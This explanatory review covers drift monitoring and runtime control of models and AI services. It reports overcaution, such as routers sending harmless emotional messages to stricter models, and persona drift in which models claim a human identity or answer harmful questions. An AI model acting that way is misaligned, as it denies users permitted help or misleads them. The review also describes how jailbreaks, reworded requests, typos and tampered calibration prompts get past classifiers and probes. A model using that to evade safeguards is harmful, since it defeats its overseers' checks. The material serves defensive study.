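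Four of the five signals need no labels. They are the MMD between old and new embeddings, a classifier two-sample test, the change in average entropy, and the largest MMD in any subgroup. The fifth uses labels that have already arrived to check whether the model's confidence still matches its accuracy.

The system updates its belief about drift using Bayes' rule. Suppose it starts a step by assigning an 80% probability to no drift and 20% to covariate drift, and the new signals are four times as likely under covariate drift as under no drift. The probability of covariate drift then rises to (0.2 × 4) / (0.2 × 4 + 0.8) = 50%. To learn which signals go with which type of drift, Lamaakal and colleagues created 200 artificial drift episodes for each data set.

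The best response depends on the type of drift. In the artificial episodes, adjusting the model to unlabelled inputs cut the error rate by 7 percentage points under covariate drift but only 3 under concept drift, where requesting labels cut it by 7.5. However, pure concept drift leaves all four label-free signals unchanged, so the system can recognise it only from labels.

### A risk bound from a few labels

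Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple upper limit on an error rate from a random sample of n labels. With confidence 1 − δ, the true rate is at most

observed error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. Suppose the lender tolerates an error rate of 15%:

| Labels | Errors | Observed rate | Margin | Upper limit | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 6% | 12 points | 18% | Fallback |
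| 400 | 24 | 6% | 6 points | 12% | Keep the model |

Both rows have the same observed error rate, but 100 labels are too few to show that the true rate is below 15%. The rule therefore triggers the fallback whenever evidence is lacking, even if the model is sound. Quadrupling the number of labels halves the margin.

Drift2Act's bound is stricter because it has to hold at all times, like the sequential tests described earlier, and for any number of labels. By the paper's formula, the margins at the first step are about 26 points for 100 labels and 14 points for 400. The upper limits would be 32% and 20%, so a 15% limit would trigger the fallback in both cases. The margins widen slowly as the system runs, to 37 and 19 points by step 1,000.

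The bound therefore requires many labels. Even if the sample contains no errors, the system needs about 180 labels to bring the bound below its 20% limit at the first step, and about 370 by step 1,000. Drift2Act requests at most 64 labels per step, and with 64 the margin alone is 31 points. It would probably have to pool labels from several steps to leave fallback at all, and Lamaakal and colleagues don't explain how it does so.

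The bound also covers only cases whose labels have arrived. In the main experiments, labels arrive 50 steps after each case, so the bound covers a window of 1,024 cases that ended 50 steps earlier. If the lender had to wait nine months for labels, its bound would apply to loans made at least nine months ago and could be low while the model was failing on new applicants.

### Results against simpler systems

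Lamaakal and colleagues compared Drift2Act with a version without the risk bound, a system that only raises alarms, and a system that adjusts the model at every step. The table shows the results for tissue images from the Camelyon17 collection, where the source hospital changed several times.

| System | Unsafe steps | Steps to recover | Cost | Needless interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm only | 46 | 210 | 3.2 | 5% |
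| Always adapt | 3 | 74 | 58.0 | 82% |
| Drift2Act without the risk bound | 7 | 98 | 18.7 | 16% |
| Drift2Act | 0 | 62 | 24.6 | 10% |

The last column shows the share of steps on which the system intervened even though the error rate was already below the limit. On DomainNet, a set of photographs, sketches and other pictures, the alarm-only system had 63 unsafe steps, the always-adapt system had 6, and Drift2Act had 1. On small photographs with artificial drift, they had 52, 4 and 0, respectively.

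Detection delays on Camelyon17 were similar, at 18 to 22 steps for the four systems in the table, so the differences in recovery come mostly from how the systems responded. Drift2Act also recovered more slowly with fewer labels, taking 86 steps with a labelling budget of 1,000 compared with 62 steps with a budget of 3,000. It had two unsafe steps with the smaller budget.

These numbers should be treated with caution. When a system can hand cases to a fallback, a step counts as unsafe only if the error rate exceeds 20% among the cases the model still answers. A system could therefore reach zero unsafe steps by handing over nearly every case, and Lamaakal and colleagues don't report how many cases Drift2Act answered itself.

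Some of the figures also conflict with the paper's definitions. Recovery time is the number of steps until the error rate is back within the limit, so a system with no unsafe steps should have a recovery time of zero, not 62. The paper counts one unit each time the system adjusts the model, so a total of 58 would cover only 58 steps of constant adjustment, fewer than the 74 steps that system took to recover. The published totals may use other units. The results make it plausible that the risk bound prevents unsafe operation, but they don't establish how much it prevents.

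### Which cases to label

Labels for a sample of recent cases can also be used to retrain the model. Labeling only the cases that a drift detector flags may be efficient, since the model is most likely to get these wrong. *Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling* (Azizi, Okui and colleagues, August 2026) tested this on two years of network traffic from 21 types of household device, such as smart speakers and cameras.

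Their classifier learned to identify the devices from late-2021 traffic and became less accurate from the middle of 2022. Their detector flagged a connection if any of its 22 features, such as the number of packets, had a value that was rare for the predicted device. When neither was updated, the detector flagged 77% of the classifier's errors but also about half of its correct answers.

The researchers then retrained the classifier every week on newly labelled traffic. They measured it with the F1 score, which combines the share of a device's connections that the classifier finds with the share of its identifications that are right. The classifier scored 0.974 out of 1 before deployment.

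| Traffic labelled each week | Share labelled | Average F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Only flagged connections | 2.7% | 0.917 |
| Random connections, as many as the detector flagged | 10.2% | 0.965 |

Labelling only flagged connections recovered much, but not all, of the lost performance. In the week of 30 July 2022, the score for the Google Nest Mini speaker fell from 0.938 to 0.446. Retraining on flagged connections didn't help, and the score was 0.389 the following week. The speaker's traffic had changed in several ways, but the detector had flagged only some of them, so the classifier was never trained on examples of the rest.

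The detector had the same gap, because the researchers updated it with the same labels. It flagged fewer connections over time, which further reduced the number of new labels. The random strategy therefore ended up with almost four times as many labels, which must account for some of its advantage.

A comparison with a fixed labeling budget is fairer. Azizi and colleagues allowed labels for at most 0.1% of the traffic, or about 33 connections a week. At this budget, they tested the connections on which the classifier was least confident, but not the flagged connections.

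| Number of labels set by | Connections chosen | Share labelled | Average F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full budget | At random | 0.100% | 0.897 |
| Full budget | Lowest confidence | 0.100% | 0.885 |
| Detector | At random | 0.083% | 0.893 |
| Chance | At random | 0.050% | 0.880 |

Choosing cases at random did slightly better than choosing the least confident ones. Using the detector to set the number of labels reduced that number by about a sixth, and the small drop in the score was within the variation between repeated runs. The detector was therefore more useful for deciding how many connections to label than which ones.

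A risk bound also requires labelling cases chosen at random. Suppose the lender's filter flags 100 of 1,000 applications, and the model is wrong on 30% of those and 8% of the others. The overall error rate is 10.2%, but a lender that labels only flagged applications would estimate 30% and switch to the fallback needlessly. If drift instead affects applications that the filter misses, the lender could overlook it. Lamaakal and colleagues suggest that operators who want to investigate particular cases should reserve part of the labelling budget for a random sample and calculate the bound from that sample.

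## Experiments on language models and agents

Open-ended conversation often has no single right answer, so a monitor may have no error rate to estimate. Researchers therefore define drift in conversation as a move in the model's replies outside their usual range. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) uses the term *persona drift* for a gradual move away from the personality the provider specified, and cites a 2024 experiment in which Llama 2 70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself.

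A monitor for this kind of drift needs a record of the model's usual behavior but no ground-truth labels. It can still raise false alarms. For example, a model should depart from its usual behavior when a user asks for a story in a pirate's voice, but the monitor may flag the change as drift.

### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of a model's usual behavior in its *activations*, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, three models with downloadable weights.

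1. They wrote five prompts for each of 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost. For each role, they combined these prompts with the same 240 questions, which gave 1,200 replies.
2. Another language model judged whether each reply played the role. The researchers kept the replies that did and averaged their activations to get a vector for the role.
3. They averaged the activations from the model's ordinary replies and subtracted the average of the role vectors.

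They call the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. For an example with two numbers instead of thousands, suppose the ordinary replies average (4, 1) and the roles average (1, 1). The difference is (3, 0), so the axis runs along the first number. A reply with activations (2, 5) has a position of 2 on the axis, compared with the ordinary average of 4.

In all three models, the axis lies close to the direction along which the roles differ most. Roles such as reviewer and consultant are near the Assistant end, and roles such as ghost and bard are near the other. When the researchers pushed activations away from the Assistant end, Qwen began to claim a human birthplace and years of work experience. When they pushed activations towards it, the models gave fewer harmful replies to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

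### Conversations in four domains

Lu and colleagues then tracked the models' positions in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations in each of four domains: coding, writing, therapy-like talks and philosophical discussions about AI. Three other models took turns playing the user. Positions stayed in the normal range during coding and writing, but moved far from the Assistant end in therapy-like and philosophical conversations.

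The researchers also tried to predict the position of each reply from the user's latest message alone. The message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the position had moved since the previous reply. This suggests that the position mostly follows the latest message and doesn't keep drifting on its own. In one conversation, Qwen was playing a broker in illegal stock tips. After several ordinary requests for explanations, its position returned to the Assistant range, and it refused to help with a fake passport in half of the repeated runs.

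History may still matter despite the two R² figures, because each user message responds to what came before, and a conversation can still escalate step by step. The R² for the change is low partly because the prediction used only one message. Even if every position depended only on the latest message, the change would depend on the last two.

A monitor that checks each reply should therefore work better than one that averages over a long window, but it would still raise alarms over benign drift. Lu and colleagues opened 2,750 conversations in different roles and followed each opening with 440 harmful questions. The model's position after the opening had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with the share of harmful answers, so it explained about 15% to 27% of the variation. Replies near the Assistant end were very rarely harmful. Further away, the share of harmful answers depended on the role. "Angel"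 and "demon" lie about equally far from the Assistant, but the model gave more harmful answers as the demon.

### Activation capping

*Activation capping* uses the same axis to correct the model while it runs. It changes the activations h only when their position is below a floor τ:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where v is the axis scaled to length 1 and ⟨h, v⟩ is the position along it. In the two-number example, v is (1, 0). Let the floor be 3.

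| Activations before | Position | min(position − 3, 0) | Activations after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 5) | 2 | −1 | (3, 5) |
| (4, 5) | 4 | 0 | (4, 5) |

The second number stays the same because the axis doesn't measure it.

Lu and colleagues capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They tested the capped models on 1,100 jailbreaks that assign a harmful persona and found nearly 60% fewer harmful responses. Anthropic, where several of the researchers work, reports a reduction of roughly 50% in its summary. The capped models did not score measurably worse on four tests covering instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

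Without capping, jailbreaks succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the three models, so a 60% cut would still leave success rates of 26% to 35%. The same harmful questions without a jailbreak got a harmful answer at most 4.5% of the time. The reported cut may be somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the layers and the floor by comparing settings on the tests they then reported. They didn't report capping results for Gemma, and none of the three models was a frontier or reasoning model.

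Capping corrects continuously instead of switching strategies, and it has no alarm, fallback or condition for returning to normal. The correction equals the shortfall, so a reply just below the floor changes very little and the system can't switch rapidly back and forth between two modes. The X-62's flight system similarly avoids abrupt switches by blending in the backup command gradually.

Capping is described as a safeguard against drift, but it also affects ordinary replies because the floor was close to their average position. If those replies are spread evenly around the average, about half fall below it and receive some correction. Capping might also make creative writing blander, since requests for a particular author's voice were among the messages that moved models away from the Assistant end. The four ability tests didn't cover creative writing.

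The axis may not be the only direction that works. *Many Are My Names* (2026) constructs a similar direction and treats it only as a measuring scale, not as the unique location of the Assistant persona.

### Drift in real coding sessions

Coding conversations looked safe in the simulations, but real coding sessions can run for days. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 sessions from volunteers for *ContextEcho*, with 28 to 2,484 user turns each. At chosen points they copied the session, asked the copy an unrelated question such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?", and then discarded the copy so that the question couldn't influence the rest of the session.

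They asked the same questions after meaningless filler text as long as the real session. A model judge scored each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like). The drift gap is the score after filler minus the score after the real session. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for instance, averaged 2.4 after filler and 1.7 after one long session, a gap of about 0.7.

On that session, 17 of 23 models had a gap of at least 0.3. Newer models varied more in a September 2026 test on ten sessions, with gaps of 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6.

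Drift was present at the first checkpoint, a tenth of the way through the session, and then declined slightly. It persisted after *compaction*, in which a coding agent shortens its history to save space. A monitor that used the early part of a session as its reference could miss this drift, because the reference would already contain it. Comparing the session with a fresh conversation avoids this problem.

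Much of this drift is probably harmless, such as a stated preference for Python. But the same sessions also caused some older models to break formatting rules and write much longer answers when they had no tools. The measured size of the drift also depends on the judge. When judges from five model families scored the same answers from Claude Sonnet 5, their average gaps ranged from −0.12 to 0.17, so they disagreed even on whether the model had become less assistant-like. They agreed on which models drifted most.

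Ding and colleagues then tested whether a short piece of text could restore the usual style of answer:

| Text inserted | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.54 |
| Unrelated exchange, three versions | 1.90 to 2.16 |
| Reminder with an example answer | 2.91 |
| Reminder alone, given twice | 2.99 |

The simple repeated reminder did slightly better than the version with an example, and even an unrelated exchange helped. The test favoured the reminders because they included the statement that the model has no aesthetic preferences, and some of the questions were about those preferences. Still, a more elaborate runtime controller should outperform a plain reminder before an operator adopts it.

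### Gubernaut: switching between response modes

*Gubernaut* (Sharma, 2026) describes a controller that switches between modes and is meant to keep a chat model's replies calm when a user insults, flatters or provokes it. For every message, a small language model scores the emotional intensity from 0 to 1 and the valence from −1 (hostile) to 1 (friendly). A separate program measures how repetitive the recent messages are. The controller uses only these three numbers to select one of four modes, each with a fixed instruction and a limit on the randomness of the reply.

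| Mode | When it applies | Instruction to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Default | No other mode applies | Answer calmly from the evidence |
| Inhibit | Hostility has built up, or one message is extremely hostile | Respond to the evidence and don't mirror the hostility |
| Reground | Messages keep repeating | Drop the current approach and find a new one |
| Recovery | A non-hostile message arrives soon after Inhibit | Treat the dispute as over |

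The controller keeps a running total called arousal. It first calculates the provocation P from intensity I and valence v, then updates the total:

P = I · max(0, −v)

arousal ← clip(arousal + g · P − d).

Clipping keeps the total between fixed limits. The rule resembles CUSUM because evidence of hostility raises the total and each step lowers it by a constant d. Sharma doesn't publish the constants, so the following table uses made-up values of g = 0.5 and d = 0.1, with Inhibit starting above 0.55.

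| Message | Intensity | Valence | Provocation | Arousal | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 0.8 | −0.75 | 0.6 | 0.2 | Default |
| Insult | 0.8 | −0.75 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Default |
| Insult | 0.8 | −0.75 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Inhibit |
| Apology | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Recovery |
| Thanks | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | Recovery |

An early version ignored valence and treated a heartfelt apology as more pressure. With these constants, the apology would have raised arousal from 0.6 to 0.9 instead of lowering it to 0.5. A later version entered Recovery during an attack, until Sharma made that mode depend on the valence of the current message.

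The controller never reads text, so a user can't give it instructions. But the small model that produces the scores does read text, and Sharma acknowledges that it can assign a positive valence to a hostile message written in a warm tone.

### How Gubernaut performed

Sharma tested the controller on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3. Each model answered with and without it, and all four models then judged every reply on a scale from 1 (calm) to 5 (highly reactive), giving 16 combinations of answering model and judge. The judges rated replies calmer with the controller in 15 combinations, and the difference was statistically significant in 13, or 11 after correcting for the 16 tests. The result missed the target Sharma had set in advance, which was an improvement in all 16.

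| Answering model | Average reduction in reactivity | Judges for whom it was significant |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.48 | 4 of 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.61 | 4 of 4 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.47 | 4 of 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.10 | 1 of 4 |

GPT-5.5 was already calm, which left little to improve. Its interface also did not allow changes to the randomness setting, so only the instructions could have an effect. The 16 results are not fully independent, because four judges scored the same replies from each model.

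The significance counts come from 17 single messages, which gave the running total nothing to accumulate, so they provide little evidence about whether the accumulator is useful. Sharma also ran five scripted conversations of ten turns each. The average reduction in these conversations was 0.22 for GPT-5.5, 0.42 for Opus and 1.06 for Gemini. For Grok, it was between 0.12 and 0.38, depending on the judge. These conversations are a better test of the accumulator, but there were only five scripts.

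Sharma considers the fall in arousal after an apology the clearest evidence that the control loop works, but the formula guarantees this fall whenever the valence isn't negative. The fall shows that the small model recognised the apologies. Only the judged replies can show how the chat model behaved.

Sharma didn't compare the controller with a fixed instruction to stay calm, although such a comparison is planned. Without it, the test can't show that switching between modes adds anything. In one failed development run, a software fault had removed the valence scores, so provocation was always zero and Inhibit never engaged, yet the run met its targets. This suggests that part of the benefit has another source. Sharma attributes the result to the calm default instruction, lower randomness and a document describing the system's identity and values. Sharma is the paper's only author and the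 founder of Gubernaut Research. The replies are public, so other researchers can judge them again, but the prompts and constants are not.

### A governor for agents

An *agent* carries out a task in many steps, such as searching files, editing them and running tests. It can go wrong even if every step looks reasonable. *Your Agent Has a Genome* (Deng, 2026) describes Governor, a label-free monitor for this problem. Governor gives each step one of four letters: X for exploring, E for executing, P for planning and V for verifying. An agent that reads two files, edits one and runs a test produces X-X-E-V.

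Governor checks this sequence after every step. If it finds 12 explorations in a row, for example, it adds a note to the agent's next prompt advising it to stop and try something else. Other rules apply when the agent makes several edits without a test or plans late in a task. The agent can ignore the note, and Governor doesn't hand the task to a fallback. These checks need no extra model calls.

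Deng switched it on in a live system on 31 March 2026 and compared the tasks before and after:

| Period | Tasks | Success rate | Average tokens | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 to 30 March | 101 | 88.1% | 275,000 | 22.2 |
| 31 March to 3 April | 246 | 94.3% | 154,000 | 14.0 |

Token use, a measure of how much text the model processed, fell by 44%. The design doesn't show that Governor caused either improvement, because Deng didn't assign tasks at random. Deng notes that the tasks, the users' habits or other parts of the system may have changed. Easier tasks in the second period would raise the success rate and reduce tokens and steps. Deng kept the agent's main prompt unchanged, so changes to that prompt can't explain the results.

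The rise in success could also be partly chance. There were 12 failures in the first period and 14 in the second. The Yates-corrected chi-square test that Governor uses to adjust its own thresholds gives about 3.1 for these counts, below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level.

In the second period, tasks that triggered a warning succeeded 96.4% of the time, against 86.8% for the others. This comparison is misleading because most rules can fire only after several steps. A task that fails on its third step ends before a rule that warns after 12 explorations can fire, so it counts among the tasks without a warning.

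The published step counts are also inconsistent. Deng reports an average of 8.7 steps for all 347 tasks, but groups averaging 22.2 and 14.0 can't have a combined average below 14. The two figures may count different things.

Data from another system support the choice of signals. In 2,000 public runs of SWE-agent, a program that repairs software, the longest streak of exploration averaged 11.0 steps in failed runs and 4.8 in successful ones. Successful runs also went from editing to testing nearly twice as often. But long exploration may just be a sign of a hard problem, in which case a warning wouldn't help.

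It would be practical to run a randomised test in which the operator switches Governor on for half of the tasks, chosen at random. The test would need about 320 tasks in each half, or 15 days at the rate in Deng's data, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 88.1% to 94.3%.

Governor originally had a rule that warned against long tasks, but Deng disabled it after finding that tasks with more than 15 steps succeeded 97.4% of the time.

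### When the judge drifts

Services that lack ground-truth labels often use a language model to grade replies. If the average grade falls from 0.80 to 0.72, the replies may have become worse, or the grading model may have become stricter after its provider updated it, in which case rolling back the product would be a mistake.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two causes with *anchors*, a fixed set of human-graded items that the current judge regrades at regular intervals. A change in the product can't affect these items, so if the judge's grades move away from the human ones, the judge has changed. Li runs one e-process on the product's grades and another on the anchors. When both raise an alarm, the method attributes the drift to the judge if the anchor alarm comes first or follows within a set number of items, called the guard window.

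Li tested this on streams of 1,200 chatbot replies and streams of 1,200 summaries. A common industry practice is to repeat a z-test on a rolling window, with a 5% false-alarm rate for each check. When Li ran this test on the anchors after every new grade, it raised false alarms on 75% of unchanged reply streams and 67% of unchanged summary streams. Li's e-process raised false alarms on 3% of unchanged streams of each kind, and detected a real update of the judge in 97% of runs on replies and 83% of runs on summaries. Page–Hinkley, a classical detector that was tuned on unchanged streams, also raised few false alarms but detected the update in only 8% of runs on replies and 40% of runs on summaries.

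The method needs enough anchors. Li simulated a stricter judge while the chatbot stayed the same:

| Anchors | How often the judge grades one | Runs that blamed the judge | Runs that blamed the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | After every 5 items | 60 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| 50 | After every 20 items | 12 of 60 | 48 of 60 |

With few anchors, the stricter grades set off the product alarm long before the anchor alarm, so in most cases an operator would have rolled back a sound chatbot. A longer guard window reduces such errors, but the operator has to wait longer to be confident that the product is at fault. When Li gave a real judge stricter instructions, widening the window from 50 to 300 items cut wrong verdicts on chatbot replies from 29 to 10 of 120 runs, and on summaries from 5 to none.

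If the judge becomes more lenient, its higher grades could instead hide a real decline, because Li's product monitor reacts only to falling grades. The anchors can reveal this change in the judge too.

Fixed anchors can't detect drift caused by new kinds of cases. *PromptOps* (2026) defines *judge drift* as a loss of agreement with human graders that can arise even if the judge stays the same, because the cases change. For example, a judge that grades refund requests well may do badly when users start asking legal questions, but its grades on the old anchors would stay the same.

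Detecting this requires human grades for new cases. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a service in which people grade about 300 items a week, with extra weight on newer products. An alarm goes off when the judge's agreement with the majority grade falls more than two standard deviations below the human graders' average agreement. If the graders average 85% with a standard deviation of 3 points, the limit is 79%. After an alarm, the operator adjusts the judge's grading instructions, has a person review them and keeps the previous version for a rollback. This monitor needs labels, but far fewer than grading every item by hand would.

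### Activation probes under changed inputs

Probes are another substitute for labels. An *activation probe* is a small classifier that takes a language model's activations as input, for example to detect requests for help with a cyberattack. It takes little extra compute because the model has already computed the activations. Like any classifier, it can become less accurate when its inputs change.

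In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones. One reason is that averaging scores over a long prompt can hide a few harmful words. Suppose a probe gives each harmful word a score of 5 and each harmless word −1, and flags prompts with an average above 0. A 20-word prompt with ten harmful words averages 2, so the probe flags it. If the same ten words appear among 990 harmless ones, the average is −0.94 and the probe doesn't flag the prompt.

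The researchers, at Google DeepMind, designed probes that use the highest scores instead of the average. In the example, the highest score is 5 in both prompts. These probes did better on long prompts, but performing well across different kinds of input also required varied training data. The researchers also combined a probe with a language model that checks a prompt only when the probe's score is neither clearly high nor clearly low. The combination made fewer errors than the language model alone, at about one fiftieth of the cost. The findings informed the probes that Google uses in Gemini. The techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt their prompts to the defence.

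*Latent Undertow* (2026) reports that ordinary typing mistakes can make probes fail even though the model still understands the request. A typo causes a large shift in the activations at the affected word, but the shift fades quickly over the following words. Probes that read only the last position in a prompt are particularly at risk.

Other probes have held up better. *Legible Failures* (2026) tested a probe that predicts when a model has confused details in its prompt. When the researchers changed the vocabulary, the irrelevant text or the amount of competing information, the unchanged probe still detected errors better than the model's own confidence did on all six models. With two changes at once, it did so on five. Outperforming the model's confidence is a modest standard, however, since a probe can meet it while becoming less accurate.

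*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tries to make probes more robust by comparing activations with a shared set of reference examples. When the data changed from one set of mathematics problems to another, this raised the AUROC from 0.63 to 0.75. For probes that detect harmful prompts, the average AUROC was 0.78 with or without the reference examples.

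### Probes after a model update

The inputs to a probe also change when the provider updates the language model, even if users ask the same questions. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the model. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. The highest rate was 15.12%.

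The AUROC hardly changed for any of the 18 probes, because it measures only whether harmful prompts score higher than harmless ones. If the harmless scores follow a bell curve, a threshold that flags 1% of them lies 2.33 standard deviations above their average. If an update then raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, the ranking stays the same, but 15% of harmless prompts now exceed the threshold. None of the 18 probes needed attention by the AUROC-based criteria from *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026).

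Shire and Kim's check needs no new labels. The operator keeps the harmless prompts used to set the threshold, runs them through the updated model, and uses the average and spread of the new scores to estimate how many harmless prompts the probe would now flag. In the first group of updates, across different layers of the models, this check caught 92% of the cases in which the false-alarm rate had doubled or halved and cleared 90% of the others. A KS test on the same scores caught more of those cases but cleared only 54% of the others, since it reacts to any change in the scores, including harmless ones.

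The operator can then repair the probe by choosing a new threshold that again flags 1% of the stored prompts. This restored the intended false-alarm rate in all nine comparisons in the first group, but it lets an attacker weaken the probe by tampering with the stored prompts. With 1,000 prompts, the 1% threshold is the tenth-highest score, so an attacker who can replace ten of them with harmful prompts that score very high can raise the threshold to the level of those scores. In Shire and Kim's test, the probe then flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

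## What chat services that switch models have reported

OpenAI and Anthropic both run chat services that send some messages to a different model. These systems are mostly filters that classify each request in the context of its conversation, so they are better evidence about switching than about detecting drift. They also work without ground-truth labels, switching models based on a classifier's score before anyone knows what the user intended.

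### ChatGPT's safety routing

OpenAI launched ChatGPT's router with GPT-5 in August 2025, and it malfunctioned at launch. The router chooses between fast chat models and slower *reasoning models*, which work through a problem before they answer. On 2 September, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that when the system detected signs of "acute distress", it would send the conversation to a reasoning model such as GPT-5-thinking, even if the user had chosen another model. OpenAI chose reasoning models because its tests had found that they followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

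Later that month, people who had chosen the older GPT-4o objected that another model was answering them. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied that the service was testing a safety router that might switch models mid-chat when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics" (quoted in Willison, 2025), which covers much more than acute distress. He said that the router decided message by message, that each switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

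A rule applied to each message separately has no hysteresis, so someone who mentions a bereavement in every second message could get alternating replies from two models, perhaps with noticeably different tones. Staying on the fallback for several messages would prevent this but would keep the user away from their chosen model for longer.

The Decoder reports that one of users' main complaints was that ChatGPT didn't announce the switches. Users also called the routing patronising and said it blurred the line between protecting children and restricting everyone. One user's technical review found that the router often sent harmless emotional or personal messages, as well as questions about the model's own persona or awareness, to a stricter model labelled "gpt-5-chat-safety". Other users got similar results, but they chose their own test messages, so the tests can't show how often this happened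 in ordinary use. It is also unclear how many of these switches were errors. Switching models for a message about a sad film is a false alarm if the router is meant to detect acute distress, but not if it is meant to detect emotional topics.

In October, OpenAI changed where it routed sensitive parts of conversations, sending them to GPT-5 Instant if the user had selected a non-reasoning model or the automatic setting (*Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI*, 2025). The stated aim was to give helpful replies more quickly. A reasoning model may answer more carefully, but a person in distress has to wait for it. OpenAI wrote that mental-health experts had guided the updates, but published no comparison of the old and new destinations with that statement.

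The same document describes a planned system that estimates whether a user is under 18 and applies the under-18 version of ChatGPT when the estimate is uncertain. Drift2Act's risk bound follows the same principle.

It is unclear whether ChatGPT still routes sensitive messages this way in late 2026. The document describes OpenAI's practice as of October 2025, and the company has since released GPT-6.

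### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic used switching to release a model that it considered too dangerous to offer without restrictions. Claude Fable 5, launched on 9 June 2026, has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5 but different safeguards. Only a small group of vetted organisations could use Mythos. Anthropic said at the launch that separate AI classifiers check Fable's traffic for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for *distillation*, which means extracting a model's abilities to train a competing model. If a classifier flags a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and the user sees a notice.

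ChatGPT's router picks a model that should handle the message better, while Fable's classifiers pick one that should be less useful to an attacker. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. A user with an innocent question still gets an answer, which Anthropic argues is far better than a refusal.

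In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of sessions had no fallback. Dianne Penn, a head of product management there, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch and expected fewer needless fallbacks over time.

The restrictions were broadest in biology and chemistry, where most requests went to Opus 4.8. Harmful and beneficial work in these fields can look alike. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. Anthropic estimates that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months.

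### The safety margin

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, a band that its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a *safety margin*. As a made-up example, suppose a classifier scores 10,000 requests from 0 (clearly harmless) to 100 (clearly harmful), and 100 of the requests are harmful. The service can divert requests that score at least 80, or lower the threshold to 40.

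| | Threshold of 80 | Threshold of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests diverted | 80 | 98 |
| Harmful requests missed | 20 | 2 |
| Harmless requests diverted | 99 | 495 |
| Share of diverted requests that are harmful | 45% | 17% |

The lower threshold stops 18 more harmful requests but also diverts 396 more harmless ones, or 22 for every extra harmful request stopped. That could be worthwhile if a missed request might lead to a serious cyberattack and a false alarm only means that Opus answers instead. If the service refused flagged requests, each false alarm would be worse for the user.

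The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Suppose an attacker rewords a harmful request so that its score falls from 90 to 70. The request passes at a threshold of 80 but not at 40. To pass at 40, the attacker has to disguise the request much better or settle for a less harmful one that scored lower to begin with. Anthropic says it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

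### Invisible limits

Anthropic treated one class of request differently. It wanted to limit Fable's help with developing frontier language models, such as building training systems or designing AI chips, because it was concerned about speeding up other developers whose safeguards might be weaker. The original system card, which Willison (2026) quotes, stated that users would not see these limits and that Fable would not fall back to another model. It would stay in use but become less effective through one of several methods:

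- changes to the user's prompt
- steering vectors, which push the model's activations in a chosen direction, much as researchers did with the Assistant Axis
- parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small number of weights to change the model's behaviour

Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, or three requests in 10,000, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

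Researchers protested within a day. On 10 June, Anthropic apologised and promised to make the limits visible. The next day it revised its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 so that flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as requests about cybersecurity did.

In a statement that Willison reproduces, Anthropic justified hiding the limits by arguing that users can probe a visible safeguard. An attacker who sees a notice knows that the attempt failed and can keep rewording the request until the notice disappears. Making a visible safeguard robust to this takes time. Anthropic could release a hidden one quickly and aim it more narrowly, with very few false positives. With a hidden limit, an attacker has to judge whether an attempt worked from the quality of the answers, which is hard if the answer is a chip design that takes weeks to test.

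But innocent users have the same difficulty. If the classifier wrongly flags a researcher who is comparing two training methods, Fable might write poor code for one of them, and the researcher could conclude that the method doesn't work. With a visible fallback, the researcher could rephrase the request, use another model or report the mistake. Anthropic also needs those reports to correct its classifier, but it gave them up when it hid the limits. That also made it hard for anyone outside the company to check its claim that there would be very few false positives.

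Hiding the limits could also make users doubt replies that the limits hadn't affected. Someone who got a weak answer about AI training couldn't tell whether the model had made an ordinary mistake or Anthropic had weakened it on purpose.

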